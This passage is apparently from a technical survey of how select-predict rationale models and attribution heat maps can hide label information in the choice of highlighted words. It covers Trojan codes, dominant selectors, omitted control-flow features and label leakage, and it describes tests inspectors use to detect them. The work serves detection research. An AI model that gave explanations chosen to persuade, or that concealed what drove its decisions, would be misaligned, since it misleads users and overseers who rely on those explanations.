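Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, explain how a meaningless pattern can come to indicate a label. Let Y be the label and T a pattern unrelated to it in the original data, such as a full stop in a beer review. Then P(Y|T) = P(Y), so finding a full stop does not change the chance that the review is positive. But the predictor receives only what the selector g passes on, so it learns P(Y|T, g), which can differ from P(Y).

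Suppose half of the reviews are positive. Early in training, the selector happens to pass a full stop to the predictor from 60% of the positive reviews and 40% of the negative ones. Of the highlights with a full stop, 60% then come from positive reviews, so the predictor learns to treat a full stop as weak evidence for "positive". The selector can then lower the loss by passing full stops from more of the positive reviews and fewer of the negative ones, which strengthens the association as training continues. In an example that Liu and colleagues say they cherry-picked, a model of Lei's type highlighted only a full stop in a positive beer review and still predicted the right label.

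Liu and colleagues ran an experiment in which the selector chose 10% of each review at random, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, close to the accuracy of a classifier given the full reviews. When the full-text classifier was given the same fragments, its accuracy was only about 58%, which suggests that they contained little sentiment. Liu and colleagues conclude that the predictor had learned from meaningless patterns.

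This is weaker evidence for Trojan explanations than it seems. The predictor did not generalise well to new reviews, so it had probably memorised peculiarities of the training texts. The selector also picked words at random, so it could not encode the label. The experiment shows that predictors readily use patterns unrelated to meaning, but a Trojan explanation also requires a selector that produces such patterns consistently.

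### Ten digits from one pixel

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that encoding can be the best solution to the training problem. Their Lemma 1 concerns models whose selector and predictor learn together, and it has these conditions:

- The input fully determines the label, without noise.
- There are at least as many input features as classes.
- The penalty rises with every feature selected.
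- A special symbol replaces each hidden feature, so the predictor can tell which features are hidden.

Under these conditions, a model that optimises the training objective selects at most one feature per input.

For the proof, let D be the number of features and K the number of classes. There are D masks that select a single feature, and since K is no larger than D, the selector can assign a different one of these masks to each class. It classifies the full input and selects the feature assigned to that class. The predictor then maps the position of that feature back to the class. The predictions are perfect, so selecting more features could only increase the penalty.

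With two classes, the selector can do even better by marking one word for "positive" and nothing for "negative". The penalty of Lei and colleagues does not quite fit the lemma, because joining two marked words can lower it, but the same reasoning applies. If λ₂ is twice λ₁ and the text has more than three words, the non-empty highlight with the lowest penalty is a single word at the beginning or end of the text. Its penalty is 3λ₁, and a first word such as "This" would be enough.

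Jethani and colleagues prove a similar result for labels that the input does not fully determine. In this case, each mask stands for a set of class probabilities. A selector that marks at most two of 100 words can produce 5,051 different masks, enough to encode the probability of "positive" in steps of about 0.02 percentage points.

The lemma describes the optimum, which real training may never reach. It also doesn't show that a model with one selected feature must be encoding, since a single word is sometimes enough to determine the label. But a single pixel is clearly not enough to identify a handwritten digit. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X, a select-predict method by Chen and colleagues (2018), on 28 × 28 pixel images of digits, letting it select one pixel per image. It classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model given all 784 pixels.

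To measure how much the selected pixels themselves revealed, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator on images with randomly hidden pixels. It could not have learned L2X's code, because its training masks were unrelated to the digits. On L2X's selections it got 11.4% right, hardly better than the 10% expected from guessing. Another jointly trained model, built for comparison, selected few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7, which resembles Jacovi and Goldberg's default class.

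### Testing the mask on its own

An inspector can check for a signal in the mask without knowing the code:

1. Run the finished model on many texts, and save each mask together with the label that the model output.
2. Discard the words, and train a new classifier to predict the model's output from the zeros and ones alone.
3. Test this classifier on texts that it has not seen, and compare its accuracy with guessing.

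The new classifier has to predict the model's output rather than the correct label, because the test checks whether the mask gives away the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg ran this test with a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time. The table shows its accuracy in percent. Empty cells mark cases where they could not get training to converge.

| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
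|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.22 |
| AG News (topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.35 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.11 | | 54.23 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 33.33 | 33.45 | | 38.88 |
| 20News (topics) | 5.0 | | 9.45 | 11.11 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.75 | | 58.38 |

The highlight pattern gives away the answer most clearly in Lei's model on IMDB, where the mask alone predicts the output 69.11% of the time. On Evidence Inference, the same design's mask predicts the output 33.45% of the time, barely above the chance level of 33.33%. Anyone checking for this problem therefore cannot assume that a result on one task holds for another.

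FRESH scores above chance on all six datasets, although its predictor cannot influence the selection. Training the two networks separately prevents them from learning a shared code, but the classifier that scores the words uses the full text. If its high-scoring words tend to occur in different places for different labels, the mask contains an unintended signal that the new predictor can learn.

The test would score 100% on Zheng and colleagues' first construction, because the number of ones in the mask determines the output. The much lower scores in the table suggest that these predictors also relied on the words, unless the test classifier failed to learn part of the code. Because such a failure is always possible, a chance-level score does not prove that the mask is free of signals. The test also cannot detect the disguised construction if the positive and negative words occur in similar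 places.

The chance levels in the table also assume that all labels are equally common. If a model outputs "positive" for 60% of the texts, a classifier that always answers "positive" is right 60% of the time without looking at the mask. The inspector should therefore compare the test result with the share of the model's most frequent output.

### Counting the punctuation

The mask-only test cannot detect an arbitrary code in the words, so Jacovi and Goldberg tried a second test. They reduced each highlight to its total length and its counts of capital letters, commas, full stops, dashes and other special characters. A small neural network then predicted the model's output from these numbers. Because punctuation can differ between kinds of text, they compared the results with those of a network that received the same numbers for the full text. The figures are again accuracies in percent.

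| Source of the counts | AG News | IMDB | 20News | Elec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 41.39 | 51.22 | 8.91 | 56.41 |
| Highlights of Lei and colleagues | 46.83 | 57.83 | | 60.4 |
| Highlights of Bastings and colleagues | 47.69 | | 9.66 | |
| Highlights of FRESH | 43.29 | 52.46 | 12.53 | 57.7 |

In every case, the counts from the highlight predict the output better than the counts from the full text, even though the highlight contains fewer words, so selection has strengthened the connection between punctuation and label. The gain is modest, between 0.75 and 6.6 percentage points, and only 1.24 points for FRESH on IMDB. The test also covers just one small family of codes. A selector could use any other property of the words, and an inspector would have to guess which one to count.

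### What a positive result means

Both tests show that a signal is available to the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg say this does not prove that the predictor uses the signal, only that there is no guarantee the predictor ignores it.

The signal may also have a harmless source, such as text length. A mask has one digit per word, so a classifier can learn the text's length from it, and some labels may be more common among longer texts. The full-text row of the punctuation test helps to check this because its counts include length. On AG News, these counts alone predict the output with 41.39% accuracy, about as well as the masks from Lei's and Bastings's models, so length could explain much of the mask signal there. On IMDB, the full-text counts reach only 51.22%, so length can hardly explain the 69.11% for Lei's model. An inspector can test this more directly by training another classifier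 on text length alone.

The position of a highlight can also reveal the label for legitimate reasons. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right side of an image. Any reasonable explanation marks the object, so the position of the mark gives away the answer. Similarly, if people who dislike a film tend to save their verdict for the last sentence, a selector that faithfully marks verdicts will produce masks that predict the label.

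The inspector can test whether the predictor uses the pattern by keeping the mask and replacing the highlighted words with words that suggest a different label. If the output stays the same, the predictor is probably relying on the pattern. For example, Zheng and colleagues' predictor should output "positive" for any single word, even "awful". But the altered text may be unlike anything in the training data, so a surprising output on a few examples is not conclusive.

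### Hiding the claim from the predictor

A more recent experiment provides evidence that a predictor does use the signal. Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, a master's thesis from Delft, used the fact-checking dataset FEVER. Each input consists of a claim and a Wikipedia document, and the model decides whether the document supports or refutes the claim. A model trained on the documents alone has no claim to check, and its accuracy was 0.56, where guessing would give about 0.5.

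Holvoet then trained select-predict models with a penalty for every word of the claim that the selector marked. In the best runs, the selector marked none of the claim, yet test accuracy was 0.80 when it could mark 10% of the text and 0.78 when it could mark 20%. A model that read the full text reached 0.92. Since the documents alone reveal so little about the label, most of the predictor's success must come from the selector's choice of words, which depended on the claim. A full-text model not trained with this selector scored 0.49 on the same highlights.

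The penalty forced the selector to leave out the claim, so this result shows that the models can encode the label, not that they usually do. But Holvoet also trained models without the penalty. Their selectors marked from 2% to 94% of the claim, and some models whose selectors marked only 2% to 4% still reached test accuracies of 0.75 to 0.77. These models apparently learned to encode the label even without a penalty for marking the claim.

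Holvoet could not work out what the code was. One highlight consisted almost entirely of the words "papua", "guinea" and "indonesia", repeated, and the model correctly predicted that the document supported the claim. Holvoet suspected that the mask encoded the label but did not analyse the masks separately. The effect was less clear on MultiRC, the reading-comprehension task, where models that marked none of the question or answer reached 0.60 and 0.64, compared with 0.74 for the full text.

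Both networks in these experiments were BERT-base models, which are very small by current standards. A larger selector should be at least as able to work out the label. The mask-only test would also work for a system in which one large language model picks quotations and a second answers from them alone. A positive result would mean less for a single model that reads everything and then quotes its evidence, because that model can answer without encoding the label in its quotations.

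### Heat maps made for a given class

Feature attributions can give away the answer even without a selector. Many common methods, including LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, score features as evidence for or against one particular class, and researchers sometimes choose the correct label as that class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove in *Don't be fooled* that the highest-scoring features can then predict the label better than the entire input does.

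Their example is a hospital's discharge note that includes the words "denies chest pain". Suppose a patient's estimated chance of readmission is 55% based on the full note, but appears to be 80% without the word "denies". If the patient was in fact readmitted, an explanation of the correct label gives "denies" a low score because the word lowers the estimated chance of readmission, so a highlight of the top-scoring words leaves it out. If the patient was not readmitted, "denies" gets a high score and is included in the highlight.

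The effect on a standard measure of prediction quality, the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, is easy to calculate. Of all patients with such a note, 55% are readmitted. With the full note, the average is

0.55 × ln 0.55 + 0.45 × ln 0.45 ≈ −0.69

If the highlight drops "denies" for readmitted patients and keeps the full note for the others, the average becomes

0.55 × ln 0.80 + 0.45 × ln 0.45 ≈ −0.48

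A value closer to zero is better, so the shortened notes seem to predict readmission better than the complete ones. But the shortened notes contain no additional medical information. The improvement comes from the correct label, which determined what to leave out.

Jethani and colleagues tested seven such methods on heart recordings, retinal images and discharge notes. On all three datasets, many gave better predictions from a subset of the features than from all of them. Leakage could explain this, but so could a scoring model that was more accurate on short inputs. To estimate that error, they ran methods that take all classes into account and provably cannot leak the label on average. The predictions from these methods were only slightly better than those from the full input, so leakage was probably the main cause.

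Using the model's predicted class instead of the correct label prevents this leak, because the prediction depends only on the input. But the highlight can still make the predicted class look more certain than it is. In another example from Jethani and colleagues, a model gives a patient a 52% risk of death, and a busy clinician reads only the highlighted parts of the notes. If the highlights show only the evidence for death, the clinician misses the nearly equal evidence against it. Users could check the heat map for every class, but Jethani and colleagues admit that this is a lot to ask. They still recommend methods that explain one class at a time for questions about a fixed class, such as which parts of a molecule help it inhibit bacteria.

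The shape of a mask can also distort tests of feature attributions. Hooker and colleagues test an attribution by removing the features it marks as important and training a new model on what remains. Rong and colleagues show that this model can learn the class from the shape of the gaps. In the left-or-right example, a good explanation marks the object, so the test removes it, but the new model still gets the answer from the position of the gap. Its accuracy stays high, so the explanation gets a bad score even though it marked the right pixels.

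Rong and colleagues therefore recommend filling the gaps so that their outline is hard to recognise. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) instead chooses what to delete without regard to the image or its label, so the gaps cannot contain information about the class. A selector cannot do the same because it must choose words based on the text's content.

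## Checking whether the selector decided on words it left out

A highlight can pass the tests for hidden signals, contain only words relevant to the label, and still leave out the reason for the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute this failure to a dominant selector, which chooses a label based on some words and then gives the predictor other words that lead it to the same label. Unlike in a Trojan explanation, the highlighted words mean what they seem to mean.

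Their example is an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model wrongly labels it negative and highlights "disappointed". In this model's training data, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases such as "not disappointed". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" makes the label positive. The word "Iran" determined the label, but a reader who sees only "disappointed" will assume that the model misjudged a mild complaint.

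### How 60% becomes 95%

Some invented counts show how the predictor can come to rely on "disappointed". Suppose the training data contain 1,000 reviews with that word.

| Reviews containing "disappointed" | Total | Negative | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also mention "Iran" | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Do not mention "Iran" | 800 | 410 | 51% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

If the selector showed "disappointed" in all 1,000 reviews, the predictor would learn that the word means a 60% chance of a negative review. If the selector instead showed it only in the 200 reviews that mention "Iran" and picked other words in the remaining 800, the predictor would learn a 95% chance, which is correct for the highlights it receives. The predictor never receives "Iran", so the model still meets the only-input definition.

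In the notation of Liu and colleagues, P(Y|Z) is 0.60 and P(Y|Z, g) is 0.95, where Y is the label, Z the highlighted text and g the selector. They analysed patterns such as full stops, which are unrelated to the label until the selector creates a connection. "Disappointed" already had a weak connection to the label, and the selector made it much stronger. This is harder to notice because the word is unsurprising in a negative review. A classifier that saw only the mask would not detect it either, unless "disappointed" tended to occur in particular places.

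The highlight would also mislead a developer who wanted to fix the error. It suggests that the predictor overreacts to "disappointed". The developer might therefore add training reviews with "not disappointed", but the selector would still react to "Iran".

### Two highlights for the same book holder

Jacovi and Goldberg also discuss an Amazon review of a book holder. The customer calls it nice, strong and sturdy, but finds it a little expensive for a piece of plastic and complains that its clamps tend to fall off. Two invented models both label the review positive. One highlights only the word "nice", and the other a fuller summary.

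"Nice" is easier to understand than the summary but much less useful. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the first selector clearly made hidden decisions, because its choice left the predictor nothing to work out. With the summary, the predictor still has to work out the label. This matters if someone disputes the label by claiming that the holder's sturdiness played no part in the decision. The highlight "nice" can't settle that dispute, since the selector may have chosen it partly because the customer also praised the sturdiness.

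Marking only "nice" is weaker evidence that the selector judged the whole review than Jacovi and Goldberg suggest. A crude selector that always marks the first word of praise or blame would also pick "nice". An inspector could tell the two apart by replacing the later praise with "it broke within a day". The crude selector would still mark "nice", whereas a selector that first judged the whole review would probably mark something else.

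### A prediction before the selection

A select-predict model is supposed to select first and predict afterwards. With a dominant selector, the process has three steps:

1. The selector infers a label from the full text.
2. It chooses words that will lead the predictor to that label.
3. The predictor receives those words and outputs the label.

Jacovi and Goldberg call this a predict-select-predict chain. The selector makes the first prediction but outputs only a mask, so that prediction is hidden. The predictor then makes a visible prediction with the highlighted text as its only input, as the definition requires, but it merely repeats the first prediction.

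According to Jacovi and Goldberg, people tend to understand a highlight either as a summary, chosen before any decision and containing everything that informed it, or as evidence, chosen afterwards to support the decision. The hidden prediction rules out the first reading. The second is also unreliable, because the highlighted words only have to lead a predictor trained on this selector's choices to that decision. In the Iran example, that predictor treats "disappointed" as far stronger evidence than it is.

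FRESH makes the first prediction explicitly, using a full-text classifier whose scores determine the snippets. If that classifier relied on "Iran" but its attention scores were highest for "disappointed", FRESH would pass "disappointed" to the second classifier. This would not contradict Jain and colleagues, who claim faithfulness only with respect to the second classifier, but a user who saw only the snippet would not learn that the first classifier had relied on "Iran".

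### How human markings can reward concealment

Some developers train the selector to imitate human markings as well as to help the predictor get the label right. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, this is why the selector prefers "disappointed". Annotators do not mark a film's connection with Iran as a reason to call a review negative, because doing so would be controversial or unethical.

The invented counts show how this affects training. The table gives the average loss on the 200 reviews that mention "Iran". The loss on each review is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so lower is better.

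| What the selector shows in the 200 reviews | Predicted chance of "negative" | Average loss | Would annotators mark it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "disappointed", as in the other 800 | 60% | 0.53 | Yes |
| "Iran" | 95% | 0.20 | No |
| "disappointed", but not in the other 800 | 95% | 0.20 | Yes |

The third option has the lower loss and also agrees with the annotators, so training favours it. This assumes that the other 800 reviews contain words besides "disappointed" that annotators would accept. If they don't, leaving out "disappointed" reduces both agreement and the option's advantage.

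Without the human markings, the selector could show "Iran" and achieve the same loss. Jacovi and Goldberg say the model has an incentive to lie, and they consider pursuing plausible explanations an ethical issue. They argue that users want to understand the decision, whereas a model trained for plausibility learns to persuade. Lying is a metaphor here, since ordinary training on two goals is enough to produce the result. Both of their examples are fictional, so they show that a dominant selector is possible but not how often one occurs.

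### Control-flow features

A selector can also omit a decisive feature without misrepresenting the ones it shows. In the 2021 paper that describes the one-pixel digit classifier, Jethani and colleagues study control-flow features, which determine which other features matter for the label. Their example is patients who come to hospital with chest pain. Troponin, measured in the blood, indicates heart injury. If the troponin value is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to the patient's risk of death. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more informative.

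A selector can read the troponin value from a blood test and pass on only the relevant scan. The predictor then assesses the risk based on which scan it receives. The highlight accurately shows the scan the predictor used, but omits the blood test that determined the selector's choice. If the laboratory had mixed up two blood samples, a doctor who checked the highlighted scan would find nothing wrong with it.

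Jethani and colleagues' Lemma 2 shows why training favours this omission. It assumes that the label depends on the features through a decision tree, where each branching point tests a feature and each leaf uses its own distinct set of features to determine the label probabilities. If the penalty rises with every feature selected, the best solution leaves out features that appear only at branching points.

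Their example has 11 features, x₁ to x₁₁:

- If x₁₁ is zero or more, the label depends on x₁ to x₈.
- If x₁₁ is below zero, the label depends on x₄ to x₁₀.

The selector reads x₁₁ and shows the matching set. The predictor can tell from the visible features which rule applies, so it doesn't need x₁₁ itself. Let A be the highest average log probability that any model can give the correct label, and let λ be the penalty per feature. Each branch applies to half of the inputs, so the selector shows an average of 7.5 features without x₁₁ and 8.5 with it. The training objective, which the model tries to maximise, then has these values:

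x₁₁ shown: A − 8.5λ

x₁₁ left out: A − 7.5λ

Leaving out x₁₁ improves the objective by λ without making the predictions worse. The general proof compares the same two selectors, one that shows every feature on the path through the tree and one that shows only those at the leaf. The proof requires the leaves to use different sets of features. If x₁₁ instead decided whether the same eight features counted for or against a label, showing those eight would not tell the predictor which rule to use.

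Jethani and colleagues tested the prediction on three artificial datasets in which x₁₁ determines which of two rules applies. The table shows how often, in percent, three jointly trained methods selected x₁₁. L2X always selects a fixed number of features, while INVASE and BASE-X incur a penalty for each feature they select. The first column lists the features the two rules use.

| Features used by the two rules | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X |
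|---|---|---|---|
| x₁–x₂ or x₃–x₆ | 24.3 | 41.1 | 35.0 |
| x₁–x₂ or x₇–x₁₀ | 31.2 | 47.2 | 24.5 |
| x₃–x₆ or x₇–x₁₀ | 61.5 | 37.6 | 27.2 |

An ideal explanation would always include x₁₁, but according to the lemma, a perfectly trained model would never include it. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's results to incomplete training. Omitting x₁₁ has no advantage for L2X when it can select more features than it needs. On the third dataset, both rules use four features and L2X could select five, which may explain its rate of 61.5%.

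Accuracy does not reveal the omission. On the first dataset, INVASE classified 71.3% of cases correctly. A method that trained its predictor on random selections included x₁₁ every time and reached 70.1%.

### Changing the words outside the highlight

An inspector can look for a hidden decision by editing the text outside the highlight and running the whole model again. Unlike in a leak test, where the mask stays fixed, the selector must run again because the inspector is checking how it reacts to the edit. The inspector must first switch off any randomness in the selector.

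1. Run the model and record the highlight, the label and the label's probability.
2. Change a word or phrase outside the highlight, so that the text still reads naturally.
3. Run the selector and predictor again, and compare all three results.

| Highlight | Output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | This edit reveals no hidden influence |
| Same | Changed | Hidden text has leaked to the predictor, or the predictor is random |
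| Changed | Same | The edited words affect the selection, but perhaps not the label |
| Changed | Changed | The edited words influenced the decision without being highlighted |

Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" produces the last result. Changing a troponin value from abnormal to normal should at least change which scan is highlighted, although the predicted risk may stay the same if both scans look equally worrying. A changed highlight with an unchanged output is weak evidence by itself, because harmless edits often change the highlight too, as Zheng and colleagues found when they replaced single words with synonyms.

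Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, use a quicker test that needs no invented text. They run the selector again on the highlighted words alone and check whether it selects all of them. In their example, when a review contains "very good", the model highlights only "very" and gives the review the top score of 1. When the input is just "very", the model selects nothing and returns the neutral score of 0.5. The word "good" had therefore influenced the first score without appearing in the highlight, which Camburu and colleagues call a handshake between the selector and the predictor.

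Camburu and colleagues applied the test to Lei and colleagues' model on beer reviews. The selection changed for 15.9% of the reviews when the model rated appearance, 39.2% for palate and 72.0% for aroma. These figures do not measure how often the model made hidden decisions, because the selection can also change in ways that have little effect on the rating. For example, the selector may drop a "the" at the edge of a phrase on the second run. Camburu and colleagues acknowledge this. They wanted a set of reviews without handshakes, so they discarded every review that failed the test.

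They also offer a proof that a review that passes the test contains no handshake. The proof assumes that if a hidden word influenced the prediction, deleting that word would change the prediction. But the test deletes all the hidden words at once, and their effects can cancel out. In the Iran review, a selector given only "disappointed" would probably select it again, because there is no other word to select, and the label would stay negative. The review would pass, even though changing "Iran" alone makes the label positive.

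*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis that builds on Camburu and colleagues' paper, gives a simple example of such cancellation. An invented model rates a beer by adding 1 for an amazing appearance, adding 0.6 for a good smell and subtracting 0.6 for a bad taste, for a total of 1. Deleting both the smell and the taste leaves the total at 1, but deleting only "good" lowers it to 0.4. An inspector should therefore change hidden words separately as well as together.

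Changing words one at a time can also miss an influence. In another of the thesis's examples, "Tastes good, refreshing", either "good" or "refreshing" is enough for the same score, so removing only one doesn't change it. If a review mentions both Iran and Tehran, and the inspector replaces only one, the selector may reach the same decision from the other, so the inspector would have to replace both. The choice of replacement also matters, since the selector may treat "Iraq" just like "Iran". No set of edits can rule out every hidden influence, because a text of ordinary length has too many possible variations to test.

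Some edits raise false alarms. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* describes a model that rates only a beer's smell and links each opinion to the nearest aspect of the beer. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it links "horrible" to taste and returns a score of −0.3 for "peculiar". Deleting "Tastes" links "horrible" to smell and lowers the score to −1, so "horrible" now affects the score, which it did not do in the original text. Replacing "Tastes" with the name of another aspect, such as "Looks", would avoid the problem.

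Liu and colleagues automate part of the search with a third network, the attacker, which learns to choose words from each text that make the predictor output the wrong label. In the invented data, it could pass on "disappointed" from the 400 positive reviews that contain it, and the predictor would call them all negative. On beer reviews, the attacker often succeeded against a model of Lei's type. This shows that the predictor depends on how the selector chooses its words, but it doesn't identify which left-out words the selector based its choice on. The attacker can also succeed simply because many reviews contain both praise and criticism.

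### Where selection becomes a hidden decision

A defender of select-predict models can rightly reply that a highlight will always depend on words outside it, because no selector can pick out the important sentence in a document without reading the others. Failing whole-system sufficiency therefore cannot by itself count as a hidden decision, since a careful human summary would fail the same test.

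Zheng and colleagues still consider the reply insufficient. They compare the highlight to the list of numbers that an image classifier computes just before its final step. Like the highlight, those numbers condense the input and are all that the final step uses. Yet researchers rarely treat them as an explanation, because nobody understands how the network produced them. They argue that accepting a highlight from a selector nobody understands is no different from accepting the output of an ordinary black box. Their argument goes too far for some purposes, since a developer who sees that the predictor received only "the" and "a" has learned something useful, even without knowing why the selector chose those words.

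Zheng and colleagues suggest that the selector should gather all the relevant evidence without bias and the predictor should weigh it. Jacovi and Goldberg are stricter. They consider a highlight a true summary only if the selector has no access to the final task, and they know of no current model that meets this condition. Meeting it would also be impractical in many cases. A selector for beer reviews, for example, has to know whether the question is about appearance or aroma to tell which sentences are relevant.

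A workable rule is that the selector may know the question but must not choose evidence according to the answer. It can use other words to work out what a passage is about. For example, an earlier mention of aroma may show that "it is wonderful" refers to the smell. The selector makes a hidden decision if it finds relevant evidence on both sides and passes on only the side that fits the label it has inferred, or if it relies on a word such as "Iran" to choose the label and then shows something else. An inspector can test for the first case with mixed reviews. If the highlight contains only praise when the review is favourable overall, and only criticism after small changes elsewhere tip the balance, the selector is choosing by the answer.

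The length limit can force the selector to leave out opposing evidence. A selector that may show only one word of the book-holder review has to choose between the positive "nice" and the negative "expensive". Before concluding that the training is at fault, the developer can allow a longer highlight and check whether the opposing evidence appears.

Troponin is a borderline case. The selector legitimately uses it to decide which scan is relevant, but the value is also evidence about the patient's risk. Although the highlight omits troponin, it correctly identifies the scan that the predictor used. But it would mislead a doctor who assumes it includes everything that influenced the prediction.

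## Measuring what the selection reveals beyond the highlighted words

In hidden codes, dominant selectors and omitted control-flow features, the choice of words gives the predictor information about the label that the words alone do not contain. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines this as encoding, in a way that an inspector can measure. The definition compares a prediction of the label from the highlighted words alone with one that also uses the fact that the selector chose them. If the two predictions differ, the explanation is encoding.

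### The definition

Let x be the input, y the label and v one particular mask. The words that v leaves visible are x_v, and w stands for what those words are in a given text. The indicator E_v is 1 if the selector chooses v for this input, and 0 if it chooses any other mask. An explanation is encoding if the following holds for more than a negligible share of its highlights, meaning a share with probability above zero:

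P(y | x_v = w, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = w)

In statistical terms, the label depends on the event of selection, given the selected values.

The right-hand side covers all texts with these words in these positions, while the left-hand side covers only those in which the selector highlights them. In the invented counts for "disappointed", the chance of a negative review was 60% on the right-hand side and 95% on the left. A dominant selector can therefore be encoding even when the word it highlights keeps its usual meaning.

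Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation is encoding exactly when two conditions hold together for some of its highlights:

- The visible words do not fully determine whether the selector chooses this mask.
- Whether it chooses this mask says something about the label that the visible words do not.

A selector that always marks the first word fails the first condition because its choice never varies. A selector that flips a coin to choose between two words meets the first condition but fails the second, because the coin flip is unrelated to the label. Neither selector is encoding, but their highlights are useless to a reader. The definition only rules out highlights that conceal something, so an inspector also has to check whether the visible words predict the label.

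Puli and colleagues let the label y be either the correct label or the model's output, since some people use highlights to study data and others to study a model. Someone judging a model's highlights should use the model's output.

### Three types of encoding

**Position-based encoding** uses the location of the selected feature as a code. Suppose a model must tell bacterial pneumonia from a common cold. Its selector shows the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour otherwise. Neither feature indicates pneumonia, but anyone who knows the code can tell the diagnosis by which feature is shown.

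**Prediction-based encoding** selects whatever points most strongly to a label that the selector has already inferred. In an example from Puli and colleagues, a review reads "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." The selector infers a negative review from "not great", but shows "terrible", which is usually the stronger sign of a negative opinion. Because "terrible" describes the day, it could also appear in a similar review of a good film, so the word alone is weaker evidence than the word together with the fact that it was selected. Zheng and colleagues' disguised construction, which marks the three most positive or most negative words, works the same way.

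**Marginal encoding** shows the features that determine the label but hides the control-flow feature that made them relevant. An example is the selector that shows either a heart scan or a chest X-ray, depending on an unseen troponin value.

The definition of encoding is very strict for ordinary text. If a selector marks "great" in a film review, the word probably describes the film rather than being part of a word like "great-aunt". Knowing that the word was selected therefore makes a "positive" label slightly more likely than knowing only that the review contains it. A careful human reader's highlight would count as encoding for the same reason, so for text, the amount of encoding is more informative than a yes-or-no verdict.

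### Three bits and an unreliable label

Puli and colleagues test scoring methods on an example small enough to calculate the amount of encoding by hand. It has three bits, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If c is 1, the label equals a with 90% probability. If c is 0, it equals b with 90% probability. The explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and always hides c. This is the same selector as in the earlier three-bit system, but there the label was the hidden bit, whereas here it also depends on the visible bit.

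Suppose that a is 1. The chance that the label is also 1 depends on what else an observer knows.

| What the observer knows | Chance that the label is 1 |
|---|---|
| a = 1, and the selector showed a | 90% |
| a = 1, and the selector showed b instead | 50% |
| a = 1, but not what the selector showed | 70% |

In the first row c must be 1, so the label follows a. In the second row c must be 0, so the label follows b, which the observer does not know. The two cases are equally likely, so the third row is (90% + 50%) / 2 = 70%. The value alone therefore predicts the label with 70% accuracy, and adding the selection raises this to 90%.

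Mutual information measures this dependence. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label when the observer learns whether the selector chose a. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This gives H(0.7) ≈ 0.881 bits, H(0.9) ≈ 0.469 bits and H(0.5) = 1 bit. The mutual information is therefore

0.881 − (0.469 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.147 bits

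The result is the same if a is 0 or if the visible bit is b, so the explanation encodes about 0.15 bits on average. This is about 0.10 in natural logarithms, which the scores below use.

### An evaluator that never learns the code

A predictor trained on the selector's highlights learns the value and the selection together, so its accuracy cannot separate them. Jethani and colleagues get around this with EVAL-X, the method behind the separate evaluator in their digit experiment. It has three steps:

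1. For each training example, draw a random mask that shows each feature with 50% probability, regardless of the input.
2. Train an evaluator to predict the label from the visible features.
3. Give the trained evaluator the selector's highlights and score its predictions.

Because these masks are unrelated to the label, a perfectly trained evaluator would return P(y | x_v = w) for every mask.

Jethani and colleagues also tried this on chest X-rays, where models had to decide whether the heart was enlarged. The model trained with L2X was right 75.0% of the time on the regions it selected. The evaluator was right only 54.0% of the time on the same regions, and about half of the images in the dataset showed an enlarged heart.

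Evaluator scores can also be low because the evaluator was trained on masks unlike the selector's. With 50% masks, the evaluator for the digits saw about 392 of 784 pixels in a typical training image and almost never just one. It may therefore have handled single pixels badly, although a background pixel would be useless to any evaluator. Puli and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing the training masks from those the selector uses and assigning them to inputs at random. The evaluator then trains on masks of the right size that still carry no information about the label.

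In their version, the score is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to the correct label. It is never above zero, and higher is better. In the three-bit example, a perfect evaluator gives a probability of 70% to the label that matches the visible bit. That label is correct 90% of the time, because the selector shows the bit that applies. The score is

0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44

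An explanation that always shows c scores much worse. Without a and b, c says nothing about the label, so the evaluator can only answer 50%:

ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

Accuracy would not reveal the encoding. The evaluator always predicts that the label matches the visible bit, and it is right 90% of the time, which is the best possible accuracy even with all three bits. The only sign of missing information is that it assigns too low a probability to its predictions. Puli and colleagues found the same in simulations, where several encoding explanations matched the best possible explanation on both accuracy and AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. An inspector who uses EVAL-X should therefore look at the logarithmic score.

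### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues define two standards for methods that score explanations. A weak detector never gives an encoding explanation the best possible score. A strong detector scores every non-encoding explanation higher than every encoding one.

Two of the tests they examine are not even weak detectors. ROAR, by Hooker and colleagues, blanks the selected features and trains a new model on what is left. The other test deletes the selected features without leaving gaps. Under both tests, an explanation is good if the remaining features cannot predict the label.

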